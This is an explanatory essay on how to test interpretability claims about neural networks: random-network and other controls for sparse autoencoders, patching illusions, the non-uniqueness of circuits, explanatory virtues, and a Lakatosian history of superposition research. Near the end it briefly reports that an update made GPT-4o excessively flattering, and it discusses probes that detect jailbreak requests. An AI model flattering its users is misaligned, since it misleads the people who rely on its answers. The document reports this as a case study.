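Heap and colleagues' examples suggest why. One item from the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model responds to the word "papers" in texts about sandpaper, proofreading and car documents. The description mentions the word, so the second model can easily apply it. Random layers scramble a token's embedding in a consistent way, so the token remains recognisable. The scores collapse in the control, which removes that consistency.

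Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each item's activity was spread across different tokens. In the trained models the spread increased with depth, as one would expect if later layers hold more abstract features. In the random models most items were active on only one or a few tokens. So the trained and random networks differed in a way that the usual score did not detect.

The result shows that a good description for the average feature is not enough to conclude that training built these features. It is sometimes taken as proof that SAEs find nothing real, but Heap and colleagues explicitly deny that SAEs on trained models capture nothing beyond what a random model contains. They tested one family of models on ordinary text, and they cite work on chess in which SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

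One can also keep the trained network and randomise the method. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) did this by fixing parts of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) at random values. On activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B, these partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. In a test of editing facts, such as moving Paris to Japan without changing the language people speak there, the partly random SAEs scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72.

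These figures make the baselines sound more random than they were. The baseline that came closest to the trained SAEs, which the paper calls "soft-frozen", let every dictionary direction move, provided that its cosine similarity to its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.) In a space of thousands of dimensions, a random start is nearly at right angles to any given feature. Since

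0.8² + 0.6² = 1,

a direction can respect the limit and still reach a similarity of about 0.6 to that feature. That leaves a lot of room for learning. When the directions could not move at all, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. This is still uncomfortably high for random directions, and it supports the more modest conclusion of Korznikov and colleagues, who criticise the measures and not SAEs as such.

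### Eighty features, or twenty

Suppose a team examines 1,000 candidate features in a trained network and finds that 80 are interpretable by some fixed rule. It applies the same method and rule to a random network and finds 60.

A paper that reported only the 80 would suggest that the team had found 80 intelligible features produced by training. With the control, the natural estimate is that training accounts for an excess of 20, but the comparison doesn't show which features those are. If artefacts are as common in the trained network as in the random one, a feature picked at random from the 80 has only a 25% chance (20/80) of being due to training.

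The excess is also uncertain. Treating the candidates as independent, the standard error of the difference between 8% and 6% is

√(0.08 × 0.92/1,000 + 0.06 × 0.94/1,000) ≈ 0.011,

so the 95% interval for the excess runs from about −2 to 42 features. The data are compatible with no excess at all. Candidates from one dictionary are probably not independent, which would usually make the true interval wider.

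One random network is a weak control because another might have given 50 or 75. With 20 random networks, the team could use the formula for p, which would give about 0.048 if none reached 80 and about 0.095 if one did.

But 20 could also be too low an estimate. Suppose 30 of the 80 features in the trained network respond to a theme across many different words, while nearly all of the 60 in the random network respond to single words like "papers" and only 2 respond to a theme. The excess of thematic features is then 28, with an interval from about 17 to 39. This would be much better evidence that training built something, although the team would have to define "thematic" before counting. Otherwise it could keep inventing categories until one favoured the trained network.

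### Six controls

The random network comes first because it can end the inquiry. The others narrow down what a surviving result could mean. For the internal atlas, the sequence might look like this:

| Control | What the atlas team would do | Bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Random network | Repeat the whole analysis with random weights | The probe works equally well |
| 2. Shuffled labels | Assign countries to the prompts at random and retrain the probe | It beats chance on new prompts |
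| 3. Simpler method | Search the text for country names, or probe the embeddings | It does as well as the Atlas Finder |
| 4. Random directions of equal size | Change the activation by the same amount in other directions | The answers change as often |
| 5. Held-out prompts | Try wordings and countries that played no part in the search | The effect disappears |
| 6. Known mechanism | Run the Atlas Finder on systems built with and without a shared store | It finds a store in both, or in neither |

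With 20 equally common countries, a probe trained on shuffled labels should get about 5% of new prompts right. Its accuracy on the training prompts is irrelevant, because a linear probe with thousands of dimensions and 200 prompts can usually fit any labels. The team should shuffle the labels prompt by prompt. If it renames the countries consistently, so that every prompt about France is labelled "Italy", the probe can learn the new names.

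*Simpler method.* In a real counterpart to the atlas, Gurnee and Tegmark reported in 2024 that probes could read the latitude and longitude of places from language models' activations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeated one of their experiments on a small Pythia model. A linear probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. When the embeddings were passed through random layers, the figure fell to about 38% at the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was statistically clear by the last layer. So training the layers adds some geographic information, but most of what the probe reads was already in the embeddings, which a comparison with guessing would not have shown.

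When the team compares removing the atlas direction with removing random directions, it should match the size of the change as well as the number of directions. In a space of 4,000 dimensions, a random direction carries on average 1/4,000 of an activation's squared length. If the atlas direction carries 1%, it carries 40 times as much, and removing it changes the activation by about √40 ≈ 6.3 times as much as removing a random direction does.

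Passing this control shows that a component matters, but not that it matters for the task in question. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that removing the components shared by a task's circuits hurt accuracy more than removing a random set of the same size. But the circuits for different tasks consisted largely of the same multilayer perceptrons, so the removed parts were important to the model in general. At the level of single neurons, by contrast, circuits were specific to a task but varied from one example to the next.

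*Held-out prompts.* Circuits often depend on the particular examples researchers used. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes how replacing examples with others of the same meaning can produce a substantially different circuit. The original circuit may be noise, or the model may use different mechanisms for prompts that people group under one task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) suggests the second explanation, on the evidence that a circuit found on one variant of a task can work poorly on another variant and share few connections with that variant's circuit. A failure on held-out prompts is compatible with both explanations. To help distinguish them, the team could group the prompts by the circuits they produce and check whether each group's circuit works on new members of that group.

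*Known mechanism.* Every control so far compares one unknown system with another. A method can also be tested on a system that is already understood. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), the neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the methods of their field to a simulated MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers and game consoles that engineers understand completely. They removed its transistors one at a time and checked whether three games, including *Donkey Kong*, would still start. Some transistors were necessary for only one game, but it would be wrong to call any of them a *Donkey Kong* transistor, because each does something far simpler, such as helping to add two numbers. They also found patterns in the data with other analyses, but could not tell from these how the chip processes information.

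Someone could object that there is no reason to expect methods designed for distributed systems to work on a chip. Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on the kind of data they were designed for. They made artificial 100-dimensional activations by adding together an average of 20 directions from a list of 3,200 random ones. They gave four designs of SAE the correct dictionary size and the correct number of active directions.

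When all the planted features were equally common, one of the four designs recovered 99.9% of them. Another recovered 3 of the 3,200, though it reproduced the activations reasonably well. When some features were much rarer than others, as seems realistic, the best design recovered 43% and the rest 7% to 9%, mostly the most frequent ones. All four explained about 71% of the variation in the activations.

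So an SAE can reproduce activations quite well using the wrong features. The test also has assumptions built in, because its data fit the superposition hypothesis perfectly and the planted features occur independently. These conditions are favourable even to the methods that fail, and a method that passes might still fail in a real network whose features aren't organised this way.

### An illusion that passes two of the controls

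Makelov and colleagues (2023) described how patching can mislead by activating a dormant pathway. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) summarises the dispute that followed.

Suppose that part of an activation is (1, 0) when the prompt is about France and (−1, 0) when it is about Italy. The first number records the country, but no later layer reads it. The second number is always 0 on such prompts, but later layers would react if it changed. The model really handles the country somewhere else. On the French prompt, its preference for "Rome" over "Paris" is

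−1 − 3 × (second number) = −1,

so it answers "Paris".

A search for the direction with the largest patching effect might now arrive at v = (1, 1)/√2, which mixes the two numbers. To patch along v, the researcher replaces the part of the French activation that lies along v with the corresponding part of the Italian one:

(1, 0) + [((−1, 0) − (1, 0)) · v] v = (1, 0) − (1, 1) = (0, −1).

The second number is now −1, a value it doesn't take on either prompt. The preference becomes −1 + 3 = 2, and the model answers "Rome". The researcher concludes that the model stores the country in v.

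This result would hold up on new prompts about France and Italy, and in a realistic space of thousands of dimensions, random directions of equal size would rarely reproduce it. Patching the whole two-number part shows that it is an artefact. That patch turns (1, 0) into (−1, 0), which leaves the second number at 0, and it has no effect on the answer, even though any information carried by a piece of an activation should also be carried by the whole.

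Wu and colleagues replied in 2024, defending their method, distributed alignment search, which uses training to find directions for patching. They argued, among other things, that its explanations still let researchers predict and manipulate the model's behaviour. Méloux and colleagues think that stating the goals clearly resolves the dispute.

The reply resolves part of the problem. In the example, it is enough to support the statement "changing v changes the answer", which is true and may be useful. The statement that the model stores the country along v is still false, however well the patch works. Even someone who only wants control has reason to be a little nervous, because the patch puts the network in a state it doesn't reach by itself, and nobody has checked what else happens there.

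### How many explanations fit one small network?

A result can pass all these checks and still have several incompatible explanations. Méloux and colleagues looked for such explanations in networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tried to identify the sequence of logic gates, such as AND and OR, that the network used.

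They searched in two ways. First, they deleted parts of the network, kept every circuit that still computed XOR perfectly, and looked for logic gates consistent with the activity of each remaining neuron. This gave 85 circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, about 45,500 in total. Second, they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that matched the algorithms' internal variables under every intervention they tried (a perfect causal abstraction score). They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

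As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms. No network had exactly one interpretation in the circuit search. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

The totals are less alarming than they look, because many of the interpretations differ very little. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit in another of their XOR networks. Two of these are identical except at one neuron, which one interpretation labels an OR gate and the other a copy of its first input. The neuron's first input is the NAND ("not both") of the network's original inputs, and its second is their NOR ("neither"). Whenever NOR is 1, NAND is 1 as well, so the two labels give the same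 output for every input to the network. They would differ only if someone intervened to set NAND to 0 and NOR to 1, a combination that doesn't otherwise occur.

The 85 circuits are harder to dismiss because they are different sets of connections. Choosing the sparsest doesn't work well, since sparsity failed to single out one explanation in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues also ask whether anyone should reject a completely different explanation because it has one more node.

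These were toy networks, as they readily admit. They did find 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, but those layers were also tiny. Several papers from 2026 ask whether the problem exists in language models:

- *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a mathematical argument. Candidate circuits become so numerous in a large network that some with little overlap must produce nearly the same output, and when the model prefers its answer by a clear margin, nearly the same is close enough. The theorem shows that such circuits exist, not that researchers commonly run into them.
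- *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that non-uniqueness seems to persist in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.
- *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in pretrained models from three families. Alternative groups were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

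The last result is mildly encouraging, since researchers can choose to study answers that the model gives confidently.

Two different circuits for the same behaviour may carry out the same computation in different ways, rather than being rival explanations. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares this with degeneracy in biology, where different structures perform the same function. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that circuits which differed because of defensible choices in the analysis could not replace one another. Assessors comparing two circuits for one behaviour should therefore check whether anyone has tried substituting one for the other.

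### Explanatory virtues

Scientists who can't separate two theories by experiment often prefer the simpler one, or the one that explains more. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) tries to make such preferences explicit for mechanistic interpretability. It begins with a case in which two groups studied the same algorithmic task and proposed inconsistent mechanisms for the same model.

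Under one proposal, a valid explanation must meet four conditions. It must be about the network itself rather than, for example, the procedure that picks words from the network's probabilities. It must refer to real entities inside the network. It must give a continuous causal chain from cause to behaviour, so a correlation isn't enough. It must also be falsifiable.

The next step is to compare the explanations that meet the conditions on about a dozen virtues. Accuracy is how probable an explanation makes the data it was fitted to, and fruitfulness is how probable it makes data that weren't available when it was devised. Other virtues include appealing to general laws and unification, which means accounting for several observations together and not just one by one. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change improves its accuracy enough to justify the added complexity. Ayonrinde and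 Jaburi consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important virtues for choosing between valid explanations.

A toy circuit from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows how this works. The input X is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if A or B is 1. The output therefore always equals X. Consider two descriptions:

- **Single route:** A copies the input, and the output copies A.
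- **Double route:** A and B both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is.

Both descriptions meet the four conditions and predict every ordinary run correctly, but the single route is simpler. Suppose that each node adds 3 bits of complexity, and that each description assigns a probability of 0.9 to the output it predicts and 0.1 to the other. A description's score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability it assigns to all the data, minus its complexity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use this score to define "hard to vary".

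Someone could then run four interventions, setting B to 1 with X = 0 and with X = 1, and then setting A to 0 for the same two inputs. The double route predicts all four outputs correctly. The single route gets two wrong. It predicts 0 when B is set to 1 with X = 0 and when A is set to 0 with X = 1, but the circuit outputs 1 both times.

| Data | Single route | Double route |
|---|---|---|
| Four ordinary runs | −3.6 | −6.6 |
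| Four ordinary runs and four interventions | −10.6 | −7.2 |

(Higher is better.)

On ordinary runs, the single-route explanation looks better because it is simpler, but it is false. The interventions favour the double-route explanation on fruitfulness, because only it predicts the new data they produce. A defender of the single route could add that B becomes active whenever A is off, but this would complicate the explanation and fix only one of its two failures.

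Simplicity also cannot decide between a description that mentions only A and one that mentions only B, because the two are equally simple. The paper that introduced this circuit proves that no preference treating the two nodes alike can favour either description.

### Does simplicity point to truth?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish explanatory virtues, which they define as reliable indicators of truth, from explanatory values, the properties that scientists happen to like. The distinction is useful, but it doesn't settle whether simplicity is a virtue or a value, and they argue mainly from the philosophy of science literature rather than from tests with networks.

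A critic might suspect that researchers like simple explanations because they are easy to remember, teach and draw. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen held that virtues such as simplicity give us reasons to use a theory, but not to believe it. The suspicion has somewhat more force in interpretability, because nobody designed trained networks to be intelligible and it isn't an error for a network to learn the same thing twice.

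Under Bayes' theorem, an explanation's accuracy and fruitfulness bear directly on how probable it is, because they concern how strongly it predicted the data. Simplicity can enter only through the prior, as a belief held before anyone looks at the data that simpler accounts of networks are more often true. This belief may be correct, but it is an empirical claim and needs its own evidence.

Preferring simpler accounts protects against overfitting. An account with enough adjustable parts fits any set of results, including accidental ones, and will then predict new results badly. This is a good reason to penalise flexibility, but it doesn't show that the shorter of two accounts with no adjustable parts, such as the single and double routes, is more likely to be true.

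Simplicity is also hard to measure. It could mean the number of entities in an explanation, the number of bits needed to write it down, or the length of the shortest program that generates it, and these measures can rank explanations differently. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that counting entities is problematic, because a very complicated object counts as one. The figure of 3 bits per node was just as arbitrary. At 10 bits, the single route would still be ahead after all four interventions. Enough further interventions would reverse that, but only because the two explanations predict different outcomes. If two explanations agree about every possible experiment, the chosen number of bits per node will always decide between them, and the objection that simplicity is a matter of taste is hard to answer.

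Ayonrinde and Jaburi are most hopeful about a less arbitrary measure, compact proofs. Researchers turn an explanation into a proof that the model's accuracy is at least some figure. Running the model on every input proves the highest possible figure, but the proof is enormously long. A good explanation shortens the proof without lowering the figure much, so its simplicity is measured by how much computation it saves. Researchers don't yet know how to scale the technique to much larger models while keeping the guarantees informative.

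Researchers could test whether virtues such as simplicity indicate truth by building many networks with known mechanisms, collecting rival explanations for each and counting how often the simpler one is right. Until there are such results, it seems safer to use simplicity to choose which surviving explanation to work on first, but not which to accept. The simplest is a sensible place to start because it is usually the easiest to test. When several explanations survive, it is most honest to report them all, for example "A alone, B alone and both together all fit the ordinary runs".

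The shared store is the neater explanation of the atlas team's results, but separate mechanisms fit them equally well, so the team should report both explanations until someone runs the currency experiment.

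## Following a framework over time: superposition and sparse autoencoders

An assessment of the atlas in its first month will soon be out of date. Within a year, its defenders will probably have changed it to fit a few awkward results, and someone has to judge whether the changes improved the framework or only protected it from being rejected. Superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, has a long enough history to illustrate how to do this.

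### Lakatos's test

Around 1970, Imre Lakatos proposed judging a whole series of theories, which he called a research programme, instead of one theory at a time. A programme has a hard core of claims that its supporters won't give up, surrounded by auxiliary assumptions that they change when predictions fail. Every programme has results it can't explain, so having some proves little. A programme progresses if its revisions predict new facts and researchers confirm some of those predictions. It degenerates if its revisions only accommodate failed predictions.

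One of Lakatos's examples of progress is Halley's comet. Halley used Newton's theory to predict that the comet of 1682 would return around 1758, and it did. Elie Zahar, who worked with Lakatos, argued that an already known fact can also count as new if it played no part in constructing the theory. Outsiders can rarely check afterwards whether it did, which is a good reason to keep a written log with columns for date, prediction, result, revision and new prediction.

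For the atlas, a failed currency experiment would go under "result", the separate page for currencies under "revision", and the predicted effect of disabling that page under "new prediction". If the "new prediction" column stays empty, the revision only accounts for the earlier failure.

Lakatos set no deadline for abandoning a degenerating programme, because it can recover. Paul Feyerabend objected that a standard with no time limit can never require anyone to stop. Lakatos accepted that people may rationally stay with a programme that is doing worse than its rivals, but he wanted a public record of how each was doing, which a log can at least provide.

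### A network small enough to check

Many neurons in real networks are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Superposition would explain this, since a network with more features than neurons has to share neurons between features. But nobody has a list of a real network's features to check this explanation against. So in *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) built tiny networks and chose the features themselves.

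The input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with probability S and otherwise falls at random between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and tries to restore it:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b),

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Column i of W is the direction that stands for feature i. Training minimises the loss

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

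where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

In the smallest case, the network has to store two features in one number. It can keep the first and ignore the second, with W = (1, 0), or store them in opposite directions, with W = (1, −1) and b = 0. For the input (0.8, 0), the second arrangement gives h = 0.8, and the ReLU restores (0.8, 0). For (0.8, 0.5), it gives h = 0.3 and returns (0.3, 0), which is badly wrong. The second arrangement works as long as the two features are rarely active together.

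The break-even point is easy to calculate. Let p = 1 − S be the chance that a feature is active, and let both features have importance 1. If the network ignores the second feature, its best guess is that feature's average value, so the expected losses are

ignoring: p/3 − p²/4; sharing: p²/3.

Sharing is better whenever p is below 4/7, or about 57%. At p = 0.1, the loss from ignoring a feature is about nine times the loss from sharing. Without the ReLU, a network never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions.

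Trained networks behaved the same way. With five features and two dimensions, a network given dense inputs stored the two most important features at right angles and dropped the rest. When features were zero 80% of the time, it stored four, in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. The changes between arrangements seemed abrupt, like the change from water to ice.

Networks could also compute with features stored this way. Computing a feature's absolute value takes two neurons, so 40 neurons can handle 20 features separately. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. Once the features were sparse enough, the network computed useful approximations for more than 40 of them.

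Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI repeated the basic experiments before publication, so the core result is about as secure as results in this field get. Redwood's team did find that the boundaries between arrangements moved a good deal when they replaced the ReLU with another activation function. The result also concerns networks whose designers chose in advance to have more features than neurons and to make most features rare.

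### What the toy model left open

Elhage and colleagues labelled most of the rest as conjecture. They thought it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". They expected superposition and the mixture of clean and polysemantic neurons to generalise, but were much less sure about the pentagons and the course of training. They presented the idea that real networks noisily simulate larger, sparser ones only as a hypothesis. Their working definition of a feature was a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and they admitted that this was slightly circular.

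They also listed ways in which the toy model agreed with real networks. In the image classifier InceptionV1, for example, later layers have more polysemantic neurons, as one would expect if later layers represent rarer things. Researchers already knew about this pattern, so it can count as a new fact only on Zahar's more generous reading. The existence of polysemantic neurons can't count even then, because it had suggested the hypothesis in the first place.

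Three other statements in the paper could fail, and belong in the log:

- A network prevented from using superposition would have neurons with one meaning each, at some cost in performance.
- Sparse coding, the family of methods to which SAEs belong, could find the feature directions in an ordinary network.
- Networks that resist adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause mistakes, would have less superposition.

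The third was the most tentative. Superposition makes each output depend slightly on unrelated features, so an attacker can alter an output by changing many of those features at once. In the toy networks, vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed. Elhage and colleagues were still hesitant to apply this explanation to real networks, because there were other good explanations for their vulnerability.

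### Dictionaries for a small model and a large one

The first prediction had failed by October 2023, as Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). Six of them had also worked on the toy model. The team forced networks to use very few neurons at a time, in the extreme case only one. This removed superposition, but the neurons still responded to unrelated things.

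Their explanation uses one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features, A to D, each of which calls for a different next word. If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts A's word correctly and otherwise has to guess among three. Its average loss is

¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82.

If the neuron fires for both A and B, the network always guesses between two words, and its loss is

ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

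Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though no features are in superposition. Under this revision, polysemantic neurons should appear even in networks with enough neurons for every feature. A 2024 study by Lecomte and colleagues, which Barez and colleagues cite, found that they can. This is progress in Lakatos's sense, but it also means polysemantic neurons are no longer good evidence for superposition.

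The second prediction did better. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on the 512-neuron multilayer perceptron of a one-layer language model. The dictionaries had between 512 and 131,072 items, and most of the analysis concerned one with 4,096. When an annotator scored how interpretable each unit was, the median neuron got zero, meaning the annotator couldn't guess what it represented. Dictionary items scored much higher. In an automated test, a language model used descriptions of the units to judge which next words each unit made more likely. It was right 74% of the time for dictionary items and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

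Replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's version preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to prediction. Bricken and colleagues warned against reading too much into this figure, since each further percentage point probably takes many more features. They also ran the random-network control, which produced many features for single tokens and others they could not interpret. When they compared dictionaries from two models trained from different random starting points, the median feature had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest match, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

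One item in the larger dictionary was a surprise because nobody had been looking for it. Base64 is a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. The 512-item dictionary had one item for base64, and the 4,096-item dictionary had three. One of the three responded mostly to letters and another to digits. The third followed no obvious rule, but it turned out to respond to base64 strings that encode readable text, which anyone can check by decoding them.

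In the same example, the number of features depended on the size of the dictionary, which raises a difficulty. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of "true features", and that smaller dictionaries merge similar ones. This explained both why some items fired on every use of one token (they were merged features) and why one context could have several items (they were split features). An explanation that covers both too few and too many items can become very hard to refute, but this one had a testable consequence. Merged items should separate in larger dictionaries, and the item for the letter P did.

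In 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues scaled the method up to a production model, Claude 3 Sonnet, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Their three dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million items. One item responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs, and when they set it to ten times its usual maximum, the model's replies identified it as the bridge. These results removed the worry that SAEs would work only on tiny networks.

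The paper also reported limitations of its dictionaries. About 65% of the items in the largest dictionary never activated. The model could name all the London boroughs, but the researchers found items for only about 60% of them. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variation in the activations, so they missed up to 35%.

### Results that didn't fit

The linear representation hypothesis, on which SAEs depend, had already survived one apparent counterexample. Li and colleagues trained a network on moves in the board game Othello and found that linear probes read the state of the board poorly, while nonlinear ones read it well. Nanda and colleagues then showed that linear probes worked if they were trained to detect whether a square held the current player's piece or the opponent's, instead of whether it was black or white. This better description also let them change the network's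 moves, using the directions the new probes had found.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues found a case that has resisted this treatment. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2025), they searched SAE dictionaries for groups of items that belonged together, and found that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. If Monday is day 0, day k sits roughly at

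(cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7).

Moving forward two days is then a rotation. A single direction can't represent this arrangement, since Tuesday and Sunday have the same first coordinate, 0.62. To address the objection that the circle is just two linear features, Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if it can't be split into independent parts or into parts that never occur together. The circle is irreducible because knowing one coordinate nearly determines the other and both are usually active.

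They then gave models problems such as "Two days from Monday is" and the equivalent for months. Mistral 7B answered 125 of the 144 month problems correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 143. When the researchers moved an activation to another place on the circle, the answer tended to change to match, so the models seem to use the circle in these tasks.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes built on SAE items with ordinary probes on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mainly using activations from Gemma-2-9B. The tests included conditions in which a good dictionary should help, such as scarce data, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. SAE probes won on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods and using validation data to choose the best one gave no consistent improvement. SAEs also seemed to help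 find mislabelled data and misleading correlations, but simple baselines did this about as well.

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wanted to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including new kinds of jailbreak. An ordinary linear probe on the activations did this almost perfectly. A single SAE item couldn't fit even the training data well. A probe on around twenty items could, but it generalised clearly worse to new kinds of request. Training SAEs on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The team made SAE research a lower priority, without calling the method useless. (Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both probing papers, so the two aren't fully independent.)

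Absorption may be one reason for such failures. A dictionary might have an item for "starts with S" that doesn't activate on the word "short", because a separate item for "short" also encodes the first letter. Dictionaries can also be unstable. According to Barez and colleagues, often fewer than half of the items stay the same when researchers retrain an SAE from a different random start, though common and clear ones tend to remain.

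### Failures of the tool and failures of the hypothesis

An assessor can separate these results by asking whether a perfect dictionary would have changed them.

A dictionary of single directions can cover a circle with several items, but none of them would be the unit the model uses. The result is evidence against the strong linear representation hypothesis, that every concept has its own direction, but not against the weak version.

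A perfect dictionary probably would have helped detect harmful intent. A linear probe is a single direction with a threshold, and it worked on unfamiliar jailbreaks, so the activations must contain a direction that tracks harmful intent. The SAE had either split that direction up or lost part of it. Suppose, for example, that one direction marks all harmful requests, but the dictionary divides them equally among 20 items. A detector that uses one item would miss 95% of the requests, even though the direction exists. The best-known result against SAEs is thus mild evidence *for* the linear representation hypothesis.

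The instability is harder to explain. The SAE could be failing to find the model's features, or the model might have no single set of features to find. Even in classical sparse coding, theory guarantees a unique answer only when the dictionary directions have little overlap, and Barez and colleagues think high overlap is likely unavoidable in large language models.

None of these results bears directly on superposition, because a network could represent features as circles and still have more of them than would fit without overlap. The superposition hypothesis hasn't been refuted, partly because it is difficult to test without an agreed definition of a feature. The success of SAEs doesn't settle whether it is true.

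### The pragmatic and ambitious responses

Nanda, Engels and colleagues on the DeepMind team argued in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that researchers should stop aiming for complete reverse engineering and choose problems that matter for safety. They should measure progress on proxy tasks, such as detecting harmful requests, that stand in for the real goal. They should also try the simplest method first and turn to SAEs only if it fails. The team still sees a place for open-ended exploration, provided it has a time limit and ends with a check on a proxy task.

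Testing a method on tasks removes one way for researchers to fool themselves, because a method can't pass a task by producing attractive descriptions. But a young method may need several years to beat a mature one, and success on a proxy task can stop reflecting progress toward the goal.

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, replied a few days later with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He defended the goal of fully understanding how networks work, and argued that the field has made steady progress towards circuits that are simpler and pass stricter tests. His main example was his own team's work on weight-sparse transformers. The team trained language models with nearly all weights fixed at zero, so each neuron had few connections. For simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a Python string, they could isolate a small circuit and understand its parts.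 Sparser models were less capable for their size, and the team could not yet keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

Gao's team returned to the first idea from 2022, building models that are easier to understand, but restricted the connections instead of how many neurons could be active, as Bricken and colleagues had done. This change makes the work a genuine revision of the idea, and the result could have been negative. The work doesn't yet explain an ordinary model, which may work quite differently.

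Parameter decomposition departs further from the original programme. SAEs break up activations. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, break up the network's weights θ instead:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C.

Training looks for parts that add up to the original weights and are individually simple, with only a few needed for any one input. A part can implement a circle as easily as a direction, so the method doesn't assume that features are one-dimensional. It recovered the known mechanisms of toy networks, including the 2022 toy model. A second version by Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey was less sensitive to its settings and handled slightly larger networks. Tests with known answers like these should come first, but most of the work remains to be done. Sharkey worked on both papers and thinks that the SAE-based approach has entered a crisis, which is when Kuhn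 would expect rivals to appear.

Christopher Potts, a linguist and computer scientist at Stanford, gave a more general defence in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). He points out that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so understanding them ought to be easier than understanding living things. He also gives examples to answer the complaint that interpretability hasn't improved any models. One is the discovery of induction heads (attention heads that continue repeated patterns), which led to better designs for another kind of language model.

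Some of his examples depend on a broad definition of interpretability work, which includes any careful analysis of how networks behave, even if it is informal. The field obviously succeeds by that definition, but those successes provide little support for superposition or SAEs.

Potts also concedes that, as far as the public knows, no analysis of GPT-4o's internals warned that an update had made it excessively flattering or helped fix the problem. People noticed it from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing the training and instructions. In August 2025, he wrote that he still had no safety success story to point to. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on adversarial testing in the near term and treat interpretability as a long-term investment. His advice to proceed claim by claim instead of dismissing whole areas fits the log well.

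### The log in 2026

SAEs are still a standard tool. Barez and colleagues describe several newer designs, some of which follow features across layers or model the step from a layer's input to its output. They report that better scores for reconstruction and sparsity don't reliably lead to better results on practical tasks. They recommend presenting an SAE's items as one valid approximate decomposition, not as the true features. They suggest a supervised probe may be more reliable for a concept chosen in advance. They call the linear representation hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and superposition in large language models a hypothesis rather than an established fact.

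Work on the toy model also continues. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) makes all features equally important and distinguishes partial representation, in which the network overlaps some features and drops others, from full representation. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) connects the toy model to the well-known fact that larger language models have lower loss. In a space of m dimensions, the squared cosine between two random directions averages 1/m, so doubling the width halves the interference. If interference accounts for most of the loss, the loss should fall roughly as 1/m, and the paper reports roughly this pattern in openly available language models. Nobody built the toy model to explain this trend, so the trend counts as new on Zahar's reading. But it has other explanations, which limits the support it gives.

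Later results have been less consistent with the prediction about robustness. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses SAEs to estimate how many features a network effectively represents. Adversarial training sometimes raised that number while making the network more robust, the opposite of what the 2022 reasoning implied. Doubts about SAEs also apply to these estimates.

| Date | Prediction | Result | Revision | New prediction |
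|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Without superposition, neurons have one meaning each | Failed, 2023 | Training can favour mixed neurons anyway | Mixed neurons appear even where there is room for every feature: found, 2024 |
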